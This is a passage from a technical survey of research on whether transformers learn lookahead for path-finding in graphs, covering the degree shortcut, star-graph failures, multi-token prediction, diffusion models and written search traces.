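Ye and colleagues show that the simplified network's weights split into two parts, assuming that no weight is negative and that renumbering the nodes only changes the numbering of the answer. The local part checks whether two nodes' sets overlap, which is the tripling method described above. The global part multiplies the total of one node's vector by the total of the other's. In the first layer, those totals are the nodes' degrees plus one, so the global part carries out the shortcut.

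Which part wins depends on the training graphs. When the shortcut gets slightly stronger, the loss changes in proportion to the average over training graphs of

(sum of D over unconnected pairs) − (sum of D · (1 − p)/p over connected pairs)

where D is how much the pair's score rises and p is the probability that the network currently gives to the pair being connected. If the result is positive, training weakens the shortcut. If it is negative, training strengthens it.

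If a connected pair is too far apart for the local part to reach, its p stays low. A p of 0.01 gives such a pair a weight of 99 in the second sum, while a nearby pair that the network already recognises, with a p of 0.9, has a weight of 0.11. Relatively few distant pairs can therefore outweigh many nearby ones and push the network towards the shortcut, which is the only part that can raise the distant pairs' scores.

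Graphs with unconnected parts, by contrast, discourage the shortcut, because it wrongly links nodes in different parts. This is why the theorem about training on graphs within the limit is conditional. The shortcut disappears if the penalty from unconnected pairs outweighs the reward from connected ones. Keeping all the graphs small enough helps meet this condition but doesn't guarantee it. If every training graph were connected, the shortcut would never be wrong, whatever its diameter.

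Several experiments support this account. In a one-layer network trained on 8-node graphs, the local part and the shortcut both grew for roughly the first 200 of 10,000 training steps. The local part then kept growing, while the shortcut shrank but did not vanish. When the researchers removed all graphs with a diameter above 3, the limit for one layer, the local part came to make up nearly all of the weights.

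They also varied the cutoff and tested the networks on pairs of separate chains. With a cutoff of 4, the networks struggled on both chain lengths. With a cutoff of 2, they solved the shorter chains but failed on the longer ones. A cutoff of 3 worked best, so the network needed examples at its limit and few or none beyond it. It still solved the chains perfectly with some graphs past the limit, as long as the local part made up more than about 90% of the weights.

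The same remedy worked for the standard two-layer transformer. After training only on 20-node graphs with a diameter of at most nine, it generalised to the two-chain graphs it had previously failed on and did better on the two fully linked groups.

Like the leaf rule in the tree network, the degree shortcut replaces a search with a simple check of how many links a node has. The tree network used its rule alongside a working climb, but here the network can use the shortcut instead of searching, even on graphs it has enough layers to solve.

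The account fits deeper networks less well. Ye and colleagues also trained these on the original 20-node graphs, and they failed on the new graphs too. By the 3^L rule, three layers can cover 27 edges, and no path in a 20-node graph needs more than 19, so every path in the training data was within reach. They suggest that networks also need training graphs right at their limit, which 20-node graphs cannot provide for three layers. But the test chains needed only nine steps, and they report that the training data contained plenty of longer paths. Distance beyond the limit explains why the two-layer networks learned the shortcut, but the deeper ones must have learned it for some other reason.

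## Why do networks fail to learn lookahead that they have room for?

The deeper networks that Ye and colleagues trained had enough layers for every path in their training graphs but still learned the degree shortcut. A network has room for a method if some setting of its weights would carry it out, though training may not find that setting. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps that lower the loss. If no small step towards the method lowers the loss, training is unlikely to get there, however large the network is.

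Researchers have argued about this mainly over star graphs. Take a star with two branches of four nodes each:

```
1 → 3 → 7 → 4 → 8
1 → 5 → 2 → 6 → 9
```

If the goal is 8, the network can find the first step by following three edges back, from 8 to 4 to 7 to 3. An eight-layer network has enough layers to follow seven edges back. Yet several groups have trained networks with at least eight layers on graphs of this shape, and the networks did no better than guessing. Branch length in this section excludes the centre, so it is 4 in the example.

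### One hard token

Critics of next-token prediction often point out that small errors add up. A model with a 1% chance of a mistake at each token has about an 87% chance of making at least one in 200 tokens. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, raised a different concern, that training might never produce an accurate next-token predictor. They designed the star-graph task to test this.

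Suppose that, during training, the network has received the correct nodes 1 and 3 and has to predict the next one. The edge list contains the pair "3 7", so a single lookup gives 7, and further lookups give 4 and then 8. None of these lookups uses the goal, which matters only for the choice between 3 and 5. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this reliance on the correct path so far the Clever Hans cheat, after a show horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues.

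Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the network soon gets the easy tokens right, and that from then on it learns nothing about planning from them. Only one token is left from which it can learn the whole method of working back from the goal. If one of the three lookups is wrong, the network ends up at an arbitrary node, and its loss is about as high as if all three were wrong. With ten possible operations for each lookup, training would have to find one combination out of 1,000, or out of 10,000 if the branch were one node longer. They prove that, under assumptions like these, the time needed to learn the task grows exponentially with the number of steps. A real network doesn't pick its operations from a fixed list, so the proof describes the kind of difficulty but doesn't predict where a given network will fail.

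The experiments used a small transformer trained from scratch, a pretrained GPT-2, and Mamba, which processes its input recurrently. Each was trained on 200,000 graphs with the same number and length of branches until it got all of them right. On new graphs of the same kind, accuracy was about 1/k for k branches, the same as picking a random neighbour of the centre. Training the models that needed less compute for up to 500 passes through the data made no difference.

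Two further tests support the account of the shortcut. The researchers gave each network a random neighbour of the centre as its first step, and it almost always followed that branch to the end, whether or not the goal was there. They also trained networks to output the path in reverse, from the goal to the centre. Even networks trained from scratch then learned the task, because each token takes only one lookup. This shows that the networks can learn the individual lookups, but not that they can chain several in one forward pass, as they must to output the path from the centre to the goal.

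Hiding the earlier path tokens during training also worked on some of the easier graphs. Bachmann and Nagarajan took this as a sign that next-token prediction itself caused the failure, and conjectured that it would also cause failures on harder tasks. One example was writing a novel, where the novelist has to decide on the backstory before writing the opening conflict.

### Too much supervision

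In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models*, Frydenlund (2024) replied that the same kind of training could succeed in other settings. He used RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to a transformer's, to prove that a transformer can solve the task. He also improved results by training on the same graph with different goals, and found settings where networks with unmasked attention consistently solved the task.

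A second paper, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025), investigates why ordinary training fails. Frydenlund first removed some difficulties unrelated to planning. Bachmann and Nagarajan had drawn node labels from 100 numbers, which allows about 10¹⁸ labelled versions of the nine-node star above. A network that sees only 200,000 of them may memorise them. Frydenlund used only as many labels as there are nodes, generated new graphs throughout training, and put the start and goal before the edge list.

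His eight-layer networks with masked attention still failed, even on nine-node stars. There are about 726,000 ways to label such a graph and choose its goal, and each network trained on 100 million examples. Each combination would have appeared well over a hundred times on average, with the edges in different orders, so a shortage of examples is very unlikely to explain the failure.

The order of the edges explains part of this failure. With masked attention, the network needs one rule for when the edge from 3 to 7 comes before the edge from 7 to 4 in the list, and another for when it comes after. When Frydenlund kept each branch's edges in order but still mixed the branches together, the networks could learn the task.

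He calls the rest of the problem supervision adulteration. Besides the correct answers, the training examples contain the correct path so far and the full edge list. Together, these make most of the answers trivial, which leaves the network with less to learn from. He argues that the network needs easier versions of the same problem, and he tried several ways of providing them.

One way to make the task learnable was to hide or replace some of the path tokens in the input. If 3 and 7 are hidden and the network has to predict 4, it can no longer follow the path forwards, but it can take one step back from 8. The method for finding 3 starts with the same lookup. Another way was to choose the goal at random from all the nodes on the correct branch. When the goal is 7, one step back is enough to find the first node. A third was to mix branches of different lengths in training. All three worked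 on small graphs, as did training the network to rank later path tokens as well as predict the next one.

With random goals and mixed lengths, the network can still use the shortcut of finding each node after the first with one lookup. So the shortcut alone does not prevent it from learning lookahead. Learning depends on whether the training data contain shorter versions of the problem elsewhere.

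Results can also be easy to misread when few runs succeed. Another group had earlier reported that random goals didn't help. Frydenlund repeated the experiment with a fixed dataset, 100 labels, and the start and goal after the edge list. Only 3 of 20 runs learned the task, so someone who ran it only a few times could easily have seen every run fail.

His most surprising experiment trained networks on trees and tested them on star graphs. In these "split trees", every junction on the way to the goal has two branches, and the network has to write out the side branch before the one that contains the goal. Each junction is therefore like a small two-branch star, and the junctions are at different distances from the goal. Networks trained on these trees could solve star graphs that networks trained directly on star graphs could not.

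This fits the curriculum effect that Maltoni and Ferrara saw when they trained on trees. In a star, the only choice is at the first step, so the later path tokens offer no easier versions of the problem.

Nagarajan accepts much of this in an *FAQ* about the 2024 paper, writing that the striking failure needs paths without branches, unlike language, and that a network should solve the task if the training data mix paths of different lengths. The remaining claim is that next-token training may be inefficient, wasting supervision that the data already contain, even when the network eventually learns the task. This is plausible, but much weaker than what the paper seemed to claim.

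Frydenlund doubts that planning is the difficulty. In one experiment, he trained networks to write the first and last node of every branch, in pairs, before writing the path. They learned to list the first nodes in numerical order but usually failed to pair them with the right last nodes, and only 4 of 80 runs solved the task. The networks didn't have to choose a branch here, only trace each one. He concludes that tracing is the hard part. But by the definition of internal planning used so far, planning in a star graph is mostly tracing branches, so his result shows which part of planning is hard to learn.

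None of Frydenlund's methods kept working as the branches became longer or more numerous. He also doesn't explain why easier versions are necessary. One conjecture is that the answer is too sensitive to a single token, since changing only the goal changes the correct first step. Parity, the task of deciding whether a list contains an odd number of ones, has the same sensitivity and is very hard for transformers to learn. Giving the network several nodes from the correct branch should have reduced the sensitivity to any one of them, but it worked less well than giving it one random node. Frydenlund considers the conjecture unsupported but still possible.

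### One branch length at a time

Xu and colleagues tested how much lookahead a network can discover when training includes no easier versions of the task. They trained a separate network on each combination of branch length and number of branches. Each network had eight layers, one attention head per layer and 1.6 million parameters, and trained for up to 500 passes over 100,000 graphs. It had to output only the first node on the correct branch. Leaving out the later path tokens removed the Clever Hans shortcut, but also anything the network might have learned from those tokens.

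To compare graphs with different numbers of branches, they converted accuracy into a skill score:

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

A score of 1 means every answer is right, and 0 means the network does as well as naming a random neighbour of the centre. The results were:

| Branch length | 2 branches | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.04 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.07 |

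On graphs with up to five branches, adding one node to each branch took the network from perfect answers to guessing. It had learned to climb back two edges but not three.

The network first learned to name any neighbour of the centre, which brought its accuracy on new graphs to 1/k. It then either quickly jumped to nearly perfect accuracy or stayed at 1/k. When it stayed at 1/k, its loss on the training graphs kept falling while its loss on new graphs rose, because it was memorising the training graphs. The sudden jump fits Bachmann and Nagarajan's argument about partial credit, since the accuracy of a network that improved a little with each correct lookup would have climbed gradually.

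With ten branches, the network failed earlier, never completing the first stage. Its skill of −0.04 corresponds to an accuracy of 6.4%, below the 10% it would get by naming a random neighbour of the centre, so it often named nodes that were not neighbours. Xu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity, because the first stage generally took longer with more branches.

That explanation is less certain than the one for branch length. Networks with more layers, more heads or longer vectors also failed at ten branches. When the researchers trained the original small network to write the path backwards, from the goal to the first node, it solved ten-branch graphs of branch length 3. The network can therefore read a graph of that size, although this version of the task never requires it to find all the neighbours of the centre.

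The larger networks did no better at branch length 4 either. The researchers tried 16 and 32 layers, up to 8 heads, and vectors of 256 and 512 numbers, and skill stayed at about zero or below for every number of branches. Some of the larger networks got worse at branch length 3. With 8 heads or with vectors of 512 numbers, the network no longer learned the five-branch graphs.

To see how the successful networks solved the task, Xu and colleagues measured the backtracking ratio, which is the share of the last position's attention to edge tokens that goes to edges on the correct path. The ratio was about 1/k in the networks that failed, as it would be if attention were spread evenly over the edges, and well above that in the successful networks with three or more branches. With four and five branches, the early layers attended to the goal and later layers to edges progressively closer to the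 centre, as in the climb through a tree.

The successful two-branch network is an exception, with a ratio of 0.50 and no visible order in its attention. Xu and colleagues suggest that it follows one branch forwards and, if that doesn't lead to the goal, picks the other. The ratio can therefore miss a working method. It also covers only the last position, while the networks that merge paths do much of their computation at other positions. For the other networks, the researchers found evidence of a backward search, but they didn't intervene on the attention to test whether the answer depends on it.

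The best evidence that the network has room for more lookahead is that it looked further ahead when trained differently. Xu and colleagues used a method called implicit chain of thought. They first trained the network to write out the nodes from the goal back to the first step, then removed these nodes from the output one at a time, starting with the goal, until it had to output only the first step. With two branches, the same 1.6-million-parameter network then solved branch lengths 4, 5 and 6 almost perfectly, although ordinary training would be expected to fail at all three. It failed at 7. With three or more branches, it solved only branch length 3, so for those graphs the network may lack room as well as suitable training.

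Pretrained language models that Xu and colleagues trained on the same task got somewhat further, up to branch length 5.

### Learning to predict the graph

In the experiments described so far, the training loss covered only the answer. In *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026) also trained networks to predict the tokens of the graph. This is closer to language model pretraining, where every token in a text counts towards the loss.

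Their transformers had 12 layers, six heads and about 21.5 million parameters, and could attend only to earlier positions. Each network trained on up to 50 million distinct graphs, all with the same number and length of branches. The networks failed when the loss covered only the path, but when it also covered the graph, they gave the entire path correctly for more than 95% of new graphs in most settings, across ten runs per setting. The number of examples needed grew quickly with graph size, and some larger graphs were still too hard after 50 million examples.

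It isn't obvious why predicting a shuffled list of edges with random labels would help. Trainin and colleagues think it forces the network to learn the structure of the graph, and say the details need more study. The task may help because the list is partly predictable. In a star, a node that has already been the target of one edge will never be the target of another, and it will appear exactly once as a source unless it ends a branch. To use this, the network has to compare each new node with earlier edges, which it also does when it steps back along a branch. Nobody has tested this explanation.

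The ordinary networks' learning curves had two jumps with a long plateau between them. Trainin and colleagues compared these networks with diffusion models, which can fill in the tokens of an answer in any order and solved the task by working backwards from the goal. The diffusion models reached full accuracy in a single jump, at the same time as the ordinary networks' first jump. The researchers infer that both kinds of network had just learned to look up single edges. That is enough for diffusion models, but the ordinary networks still have to combine several lookups before they can output the first step, and they learn this only at the second jump.

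This resembles the two stages that Xu and colleagues saw. A network that can follow edges but can't choose a branch would get about 1/k of the paths right, so the plateau may be the same state in which the smaller network got stuck, but here the loss on graph tokens seems to help the network leave it. In Trainin and colleagues' experiments, larger networks still went through the plateau but generally needed fewer examples to leave it.

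### Which disagreements vanish

The table lists the main results with branch lengths on one convention.

| Study | Branch length | Training graphs | Loss covers | Lengths mixed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bachmann and Nagarajan | 4 and up | 200,000, repeated | path | no | guessing |
| Frydenlund, baseline | 4 | 100 million, new | path | no | guessing |
| Frydenlund, mixed lengths | 4 and up | 100 million, new | path | yes | learned on small graphs |
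| Xu and colleagues | 3 | 100,000, repeated | first node | no | learned with up to 5 branches |
| Xu and colleagues | 4 | 100,000, repeated | first node | no | guessing |
| Trainin and colleagues | 4 and up | up to 50 million, new | path | no | failed |
| Trainin and colleagues | 4 and up | up to 50 million, new | graph and path | no | over 95% in most settings |
| Saparov and colleagues, star graphs | many | 883 million, new | next node | yes | 100% |

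Xu and colleagues' success is consistent with the original failure because Bachmann and Nagarajan didn't test branches as short as 3. In both studies, networks trained from scratch do no better than guessing at length 4 with shuffled edges, masked attention, a single branch length and a loss that covers only the answer. This holds for both 100,000 and 100 million graphs, whether the networks have to output the whole path or only its first node.

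The networks that gave Saparov and colleagues near-perfect results differed from the failing ones in several ways. They used unmasked attention, trained on far more graphs, and saw many branch lengths. Xu and colleagues and Frydenlund both point to the mixture of lengths. A network that has learned to look two steps ahead needs only one more round of the same computation to look three steps ahead, so short branches work as a curriculum for long ones. The short branches don't have to be presented first, because learning them lowers the loss first anyway. Frydenlund's experiment with mixed lengths supports this explanation most directly, since he kept the network and the amount of data the same, while the comparison with Saparov and colleagues cannot isolate the effect of mixing.

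Trainin and colleagues present their result as evidence against the claim that ordinary language models can't solve the task. Their result and Bachmann and Nagarajan's can both be right, because Bachmann and Nagarajan blamed the training objective rather than the architecture, and the successful networks had a different objective. But the original claim was too broad, since ordinary next-token training does produce lookahead in a star graph when the data contain shorter branches or the loss covers the graph.

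The cause remains partly in dispute. Bachmann and Nagarajan were right that networks learn poorly from a single hard token, since the networks Xu and colleagues trained on that token alone failed at the same branch length. But networks can learn the task with the shortcut in place, so the shortcut is better seen as one way a task can lack easier versions of itself. It is still unclear why a network needs those easier versions for three lookups but not for two.

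### Larger graphs and larger networks

If networks failed only because they lacked easy examples, training on a mix of lookaheads would fix the problem. Saparov and colleagues tested this by training eight-layer networks on balanced graphs and increasing the maximum number of nodes. For each maximum size, they trained 14 networks that differed only in random seed, each on 236 million examples.

A network counted as having learned the task if it got at least 99.5% of its training examples right. As the graphs got larger, the share of networks that learned the task fell until success was extremely rare. Even the best successful network at each size had a higher loss on new graphs as the size increased.

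Larger networks did not help. The researchers fixed the maximum graph size at 31 nodes and trained four networks at each of a wide range of parameter counts. The loss plateaued at about 1, and larger networks reached this plateau sooner, but the amount of training needed to get past it showed no clear relation to network size. A network would get roughly this loss by dividing its guess among two or three nodes. That would fit a network that has found the possible next steps but can't yet tell which one leads to the goal, although the researchers did not check what the networks were doing at that point.

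They also repeated the tests in a set-up closer to current language models, with masked attention, learned token vectors, and rotary position embeddings. These networks had the same trouble with larger graphs, and making them bigger did not help either.

This seems to conflict with the results of Trainin and colleagues, whose larger networks needed fewer examples. The tasks differ in the kind of graph and in whether the loss covers the graph tokens, among other things. In both, though, a larger network reaches or leaves the plateau sooner but does not avoid it. No study has tested whether a loss on graph tokens would also help with the balanced graphs.

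The 14 runs also provide fairly direct evidence that a network can have room for a method and still not learn it. At sizes where some networks succeed and others fail, the networks share an architecture and the same kind of training data, so the failed ones must have had room for the method the successful ones found. At sizes where no network succeeds, the experiment doesn't show whether the networks lacked room for the method or failed to find it. Eight layers should be deep enough, since ideal merging would cover 128 edges, but the networks could lack room in some other way.

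## What changes when the training target or the output format changes?

Making a network bigger did little for star graphs, but Xu and colleagues got the same small network to look further ahead by training it differently. Researchers have kept the architecture roughly fixed and changed what the network must predict in three main ways: training it on several future tokens at once, letting it fill in the path in any order, or having it write out a search before answering. With these changes, the network usually learns path-finding more easily, and often learns a different algorithm.

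The nine-node star is again a useful example, with start 1 and goal 8:

```
1 → 3 → 7 → 4 → 8
1 → 5 → 2 → 6 → 9
```

Branch length excludes the centre, so it is 4 here.

### Training on several future tokens

In next-token prediction, the vector at each position passes through one output head, a final map that gives every possible token a score. Multi-token prediction adds more output heads on top of the same layers. The second head predicts the token two places ahead, the third predicts the token three places ahead, and so on. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, used this loss with k output heads:

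L = −(1/T) Σₜ (1/k) Σₘ log pₘ(xₜ₊ₘ | x₁, …, xₜ)

Here T is the length of the sequence, m runs from 1 to k, and pₘ is the probability that output head m gives to the correct token m places ahead. With k = 1, this is next-token prediction. After training, only the first output head generates the answer, one token at a time.

On star graphs with two branches of length 4, a network with 16 million weights and two output heads found the path every time after training on 500,000 graphs. The same network with one output head stayed at 50% accuracy, the same as guessing, regardless of how much data it trained on.

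The example suggests why one extra prediction can matter so much. At node 1, the first output head must predict node 3, which takes three lookups back from the goal, while the second must predict node 7, which takes only two. The small networks that Xu and colleagues trained could learn two lookups but not three, so the second head provides the kind of easier problem that star graphs otherwise lack.

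Huang and colleagues tested whether multi-token prediction helps only by disabling the Clever Hans shortcut, in which the network uses the correct path so far to predict the next node instead of planning. They trained on binary trees that branch at every step, so the previous node never determines the next one. Next-token networks now improved with more data and more weights, but multi-token networks were still better in most settings, especially with little data or a small network. The researchers consider the comparison more meaningful in those conditions because a large next-token network with enough data might memorise every possible problem.

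This rules out the shortcut as the whole explanation. It is weaker evidence that the shortcut caused the failure on star graphs, because the trees also contain choices close to the goal. These are easier versions of the first choice, and next-token networks may have improved because of them.

Next-token prediction can also solve star graphs. The ordinary networks of Trainin and colleagues did so when the loss covered the graph tokens, but they needed up to 50 million graphs. Multi-token prediction needed far less data.

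Huang and colleagues also tested two problems without graphs. In Countdown, the network must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 19 from 11, 14, 40 and 97 with (97 − 40) / (14 − 11). In 3-SAT, it must find true or false values for seven variables that satisfy 45 clauses. The table gives accuracy in per cent by number of output heads.

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
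| Countdown | 60.3 | 60.4 | 63.2 | 62.1 | 62.8 | 63.2 | 64.9 |
| 3-SAT | 10.4 | 28.2 | 69.5 | 63.1 | 82.8 | 82.0 | 87.5 |

The gain depends heavily on the task. It is very large on 3-SAT but under five points on Countdown, even with seven output heads. It also doesn't always increase with each added head.

### Why the extra output head helps

To find the mechanism, Huang and colleagues shrank the problem to two branches of length 2 and a simplified transformer with two layers and one attention head in each. One of their inputs was:

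3 7 · 6 0 · 7 2 · 3 6 · 0 · 3

In one example, the goal is 0, the start is 3, and the correct next node is 6. The network trained with two output heads solved this in two steps. In layer 1, each position copies the token just before it, so the last position receives the goal, 0, and the 0 in the edge "6 0" receives 6. In layer 2, which acts as a deduction head, the last position uses the goal to find that 0 in the edge list and copies the 6 stored there. The goal also appears in the second-to-last position, where copying would return the wrong node, so the network learns a negative weight that blocks it.

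The next-token network had room for this circuit and did not learn it. Huang and colleagues explain this through the gradient, the direction in which training moves the weights. At the start, layer 2 attends equally to all ten positions, so the first output head sees an average of whatever layer 1 has gathered everywhere. The right answer is always somewhere in the edge list and never in the second-to-last position, which holds the goal. Layer 1 can therefore raise the probability of the right answer slightly by attending to the edge list at large. Raising its weight on the previous position changes that probability at a rate of

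(1/10) · (1/648 − 1/100) ≈ −0.0008

while raising its weight on any position further back changes it at a rate of

(1/10) · (1/648 + 1/400) ≈ +0.0004

So the first training steps push layer 1 away from copying the previous token, which is exactly what the circuit needs it to do.

In the simplified network, the second output head reads layer 1 directly and is trained to predict the goal. The goal is always one position back, so from the first training step this loss rewards layer 1 for copying the previous token, even if layer 2 performs badly. Once layer 1 has learned to copy, layer 2 only needs to match the goal to its place in the edge list. Huang and colleagues call this gradient decoupling and prove that the two stages lead to the circuit.

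The proof makes strong assumptions. It fixes which layer each output head reads, makes layer 1's attention depend only on the distance between positions, and freezes layer 1 before training layer 2. For next-token training, it covers only the initial direction of the gradient. The task is also very easy because it requires only one step back. The eight-layer networks of Xu and colleagues learned two steps back with next-token prediction. The proved failure therefore applies to the simplified network, and the same difficulty in larger networks must begin at greater lengths.

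Huang and colleagues also trained a standard network with eight layers, eight attention heads per layer and 25 million weights on star graphs with five branches of length 4. With next-token prediction, it solved 97% of training graphs but only 20% of new ones, the same as picking a branch at random. With multi-token prediction, using three output heads, it solved 100% of both. When choosing the first node, the next-token network attended mainly to the start, in layers 7 and 8, while the multi-token network attended mainly to the goal, in layers 3 and 4.

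This fits a search that begins at the goal, and the two networks differ strikingly. But the attention maps are averaged over all heads and 544 test graphs, and they mainly show where the search begins. They don't establish that later layers follow the three edges back to the first node, and we can't tell whether the answer depends on the attention without intervening on it.

### Filling in the path from the goal

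A discrete diffusion model is trained to predict masked tokens from the unmasked tokens on both sides. To answer a path question, it starts with every path token masked, then runs the whole network repeatedly, usually revealing one more token each time.

Trainin and colleagues gave their diffusion models the same transformer backbone as their ordinary networks, except that each position could attend in both directions. Across 20,000 test graphs, the models consistently revealed the path backward, from the goal to the start. For the nine-node star, the model copies 8 from the prompt, then looks up 4, then 7, then 3. The hardest token for an ordinary network, 3, takes one lookup here because 7 is already in place.

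To test whether this explains why diffusion models needed fewer examples, the researchers changed the task so that both kinds of network faced the same lookups:

| Task | Output for the example | Most lookups in one pass, ordinary | Most lookups in one pass, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | the path 1 3 7 4 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Reversed | the path from 8 back to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First choice only | 3 | 3 | 3 |
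| Hinted | the rest of the path, given 1 and 3 | 1 | 1 |

On the original task, the ordinary networks needed many more examples than the diffusion models, and the gap widened as graphs grew. On the other three tasks, both needed about the same number. The first-choice-only task is the most informative, because a diffusion model that outputs only one node cannot write later nodes first, and its advantage disappeared. This is good evidence that the advantage comes from the order in which the model fills in the path.

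Trainin and colleagues also made the model reveal several tokens at a time, on graphs with two branches of length 19. With one or two tokens per run, it got over 99% of path tokens right. With four, accuracy fell to 76%. With eight, it fell to 36%, and the model got tokens in the middle of the path right only about 4% of the time. The model also began revealing some tokens from the start of the path. The researchers take this as a sign that it had learned something about longer lookups, but not reliably enough to use it.

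The order in which the model fills in the path is not fixed. When the prompt included a middle node of the path, in a graph with junctions at both ends, the model worked outwards from that node in both directions. When the model had to finish the first half of a ten-node path before starting the second, it filled in the first half from left to right, then worked mostly backwards through the second. One plausible reason is that the model reveals the tokens it is most confident about, which are usually those next to a known node, so it would not need to plan the order.

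### Depth maps, and whether this is planning

The two kinds of network also represent the graph differently. Trainin and colleagues grouped the vectors for the nodes in the edge list by similarity and measured how well the groups matched each node's distance from the centre. The match was much better in the ordinary networks than in the diffusion models, where it stayed low in every layer. The ordinary networks soon lost the grouping by node number, while the diffusion models kept it until much later. The researchers conclude that the ordinary network builds a depth map of the graph, while the diffusion model matches node numbers one edge at a time.

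That interpretation fits the control tasks, but the network can't find the path from a depth map alone. Nodes 3 and 5 are equally far from the centre, so distance doesn't determine which of them leads to 8. The network must also represent which branch each node is on, and the grouping by depth doesn't measure that. In the diffusion model's first layer, nodes within each group were also ordered by depth, so some of this information is already present.

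Mamba, a recurrent architecture that also writes from left to right, kept an even stronger record of depth than the diffusion model and learned more smoothly than the ordinary transformer. It still needed more examples than the diffusion model, so the order of writing is a more likely cause of the gap than the transformer architecture.

Trainin and colleagues conclude that the diffusion models found an efficient shortcut instead of learning to look ahead. This is right for the original task by the definition of internal planning used so far. The forward pass that chooses the first step doesn't have to work out later steps, because earlier passes have already written them into the answer.

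Still, the whole process could reasonably be called planning. The model chooses its first step based on a complete route to the goal, and most people would say that someone who solved a maze from the exit had planned. The method also gives right answers on any star graph, unlike the degree shortcut or the leaf rule. The disagreement is mostly about whether to judge one forward pass or the whole run of them. If the question is what a network can do without writing anything, only the single pass counts, and the first-choice-only task shows no clear advantage for diffusion models there.

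The method also depends on one direction being easy. If a goal had several parents, as it can in a directed acyclic graph, the model would face a choice going backward as well as forward. Trainin and colleagues say it is unclear whether diffusion would help when both directions are equally ambiguous. Their two-sided graph doesn't settle this, because the prompt included the middle node, which gave the model a place to start without having to choose.

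### Writing the search before the answer

An ordinary network can get the same benefit by writing the steps in an order that makes each one easy. The one-layer network of Yang and colleagues writes the path through a tree from goal to root, then writes it again from root to goal. They show how two attention heads can divide this work, with one finding the next node and the other tracking whether the network is going up or down the tree.

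In the 16-node tree with root 8 and goal 9, the path is 8, 12, 5, 0, 9. The network works with pairs of nodes, and each edge in the prompt is a (parent, child) pair. At each step, the first head finds a pair whose second node is the current one and writes it in reverse order. Going up, it finds (0, 9) and writes (9, 0), then finds (5, 0) and writes (0, 5), continuing until it writes (12, 8). At the root, the second head switches the stage, and the network reverses its last pair to get (8, 12).

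On the way down, the same rule would match two pairs at node 12: the edge (8, 12) from the prompt and the pair (5, 12), which the network wrote on the way up. The stage label makes the first head select the pair the network wrote, so the network writes (12, 5) and moves towards the goal. The network doesn't need to distinguish between 5 and 7, the two children of 12, because only 5 appears in the pairs it wrote.

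Yang and colleagues proved that gradient descent finds this solution when the network is trained on perfect binary trees, in which every node above the bottom level has two children. The trained network also works on trees of other shapes, and small experiments on 1,024 test trees with up to three children per node supported this. But each training example contained the full trace, including the stage labels. The proof therefore shows that a network can learn a method from worked examples, which is much easier than discovering one from final answers.

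In a general directed graph, going back from the goal can lead to dead ends, so a network that writes its search may need to recover from mistakes. Depth-first search does this by moving to any unvisited child of the current node, and stepping back to the previous node when there are none left. Ma and Sojoudi built a two-layer transformer by hand that writes out such a search. If it starts down the wrong branch of the nine-node star, it writes:

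1 5 2 6 9 6 2 5 1 3 7 4 8

The first layer copies the preceding node into each position, so each edge's target also holds its source and each node in the trace also holds the one before it. The second layer has two attention heads. The forward head adds a score c₁ to every child of the current node and subtracts c₁ from nodes already in the trace. The backtracking head adds a smaller score c₂ to the node from which the search first reached the current node, and cancels the scores of branches the search has finished. When the search returns from 6 to 2, the forward head's score for 6 is zero because 6 is already in the trace. The backtracking head leaves c₂ on 5, so the network writes 5. When the search returns to 1, the unvisited child 3 gets the larger score c₁, so the network writes 3.

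This network always finds a path if one exists, without looking more than one edge ahead. It uses the goal only to know when to stop, so in this example it takes 12 moves to find a path of four edges. Writing out the search therefore removes the need to look further ahead but makes the output longer.

Ma and Sojoudi also prove that one layer is inefficient for this search. On dense graphs with N nodes, the product of head count, vector length and numerical precision must grow at least as fast as N² in a one-layer network, while two layers need only about N log N. This is consistent with the one-layer result on trees, where the input already joins the two ends of each edge in a single vector. Ma and Sojoudi's network receives the two ends as separate tokens and needs its first layer to join them.

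Their proof covers training with the first layer fixed, the second started from chosen weights, and relabelled copies of one small graph as the data. The trained network makes valid moves on every directed graph of the same size. In an experiment with 16 nodes, they tested it on 64,325 search states from 300 random graphs. The network got most kinds of state right early in training. The last ones took about 500 times as long, and involved a node with both an unvisited child and an edge back to the node the search came from. Both heads add some score to that earlier node, so it competes with the child for longer.

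### Written steps do not always make learning easy

Saparov and colleagues had already trained transformers to write out a search, with less encouraging results. In their depth-first task, the network received a graph and a list of the nodes visited so far, and had to output the next one. Three layers were enough to learn every graph size they tried, which suggests that the number of layers need not grow with the graph. But learning became harder as the graphs grew. Bigger networks needed fewer examples but more computation per example, so they had no advantage in total computation.

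Unlike Ma and Sojoudi's trace, the one used by Saparov and colleagues lists each node only once, and this difference may matter. After the dead end at 9, the next node would be 3, so the network has to find, in one pass, an earlier node that still has an unvisited child. Ma and Sojoudi's network would write 6, 2, 5 and 1 on the way back and do one small lookup for each. Saparov and colleagues found that long jumps back were rare in randomly generated examples, and a seven-layer network handled them poorly. Inserting blank tokens at random between the visited nodes helped, but it did not solve the problem with larger graphs.

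They also tried selection-inference, which splits each search step in two. The network first selects a visited node that has an unvisited child, then names one of that node's unvisited children. Four-layer networks again struggled more as graphs grew, and making the networks larger did not help.

A short, correct program for written search exists, but ordinary training can still have trouble finding it on large graphs. Ma and Sojoudi's proof fixes the first layer and chooses the starting weights, which avoids much of this trouble. Written steps reduce what each forward pass has to do, but the network still has to learn to read a long list of edges.

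The easiest case is a backward trace on a star graph, where every node has one parent and there are no dead ends. Xu and colleagues trained models to write this trace before the answer, and after only 20 training updates the models solved graphs that need 20 steps of lookahead. Their small network had failed at three lookups without the trace. The training data included the correct intermediate steps, so the models only had to learn one lookup and repeat it. The failure without the trace therefore can't come from difficulty reading the graph or following an edge.

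### Moving the written steps back inside

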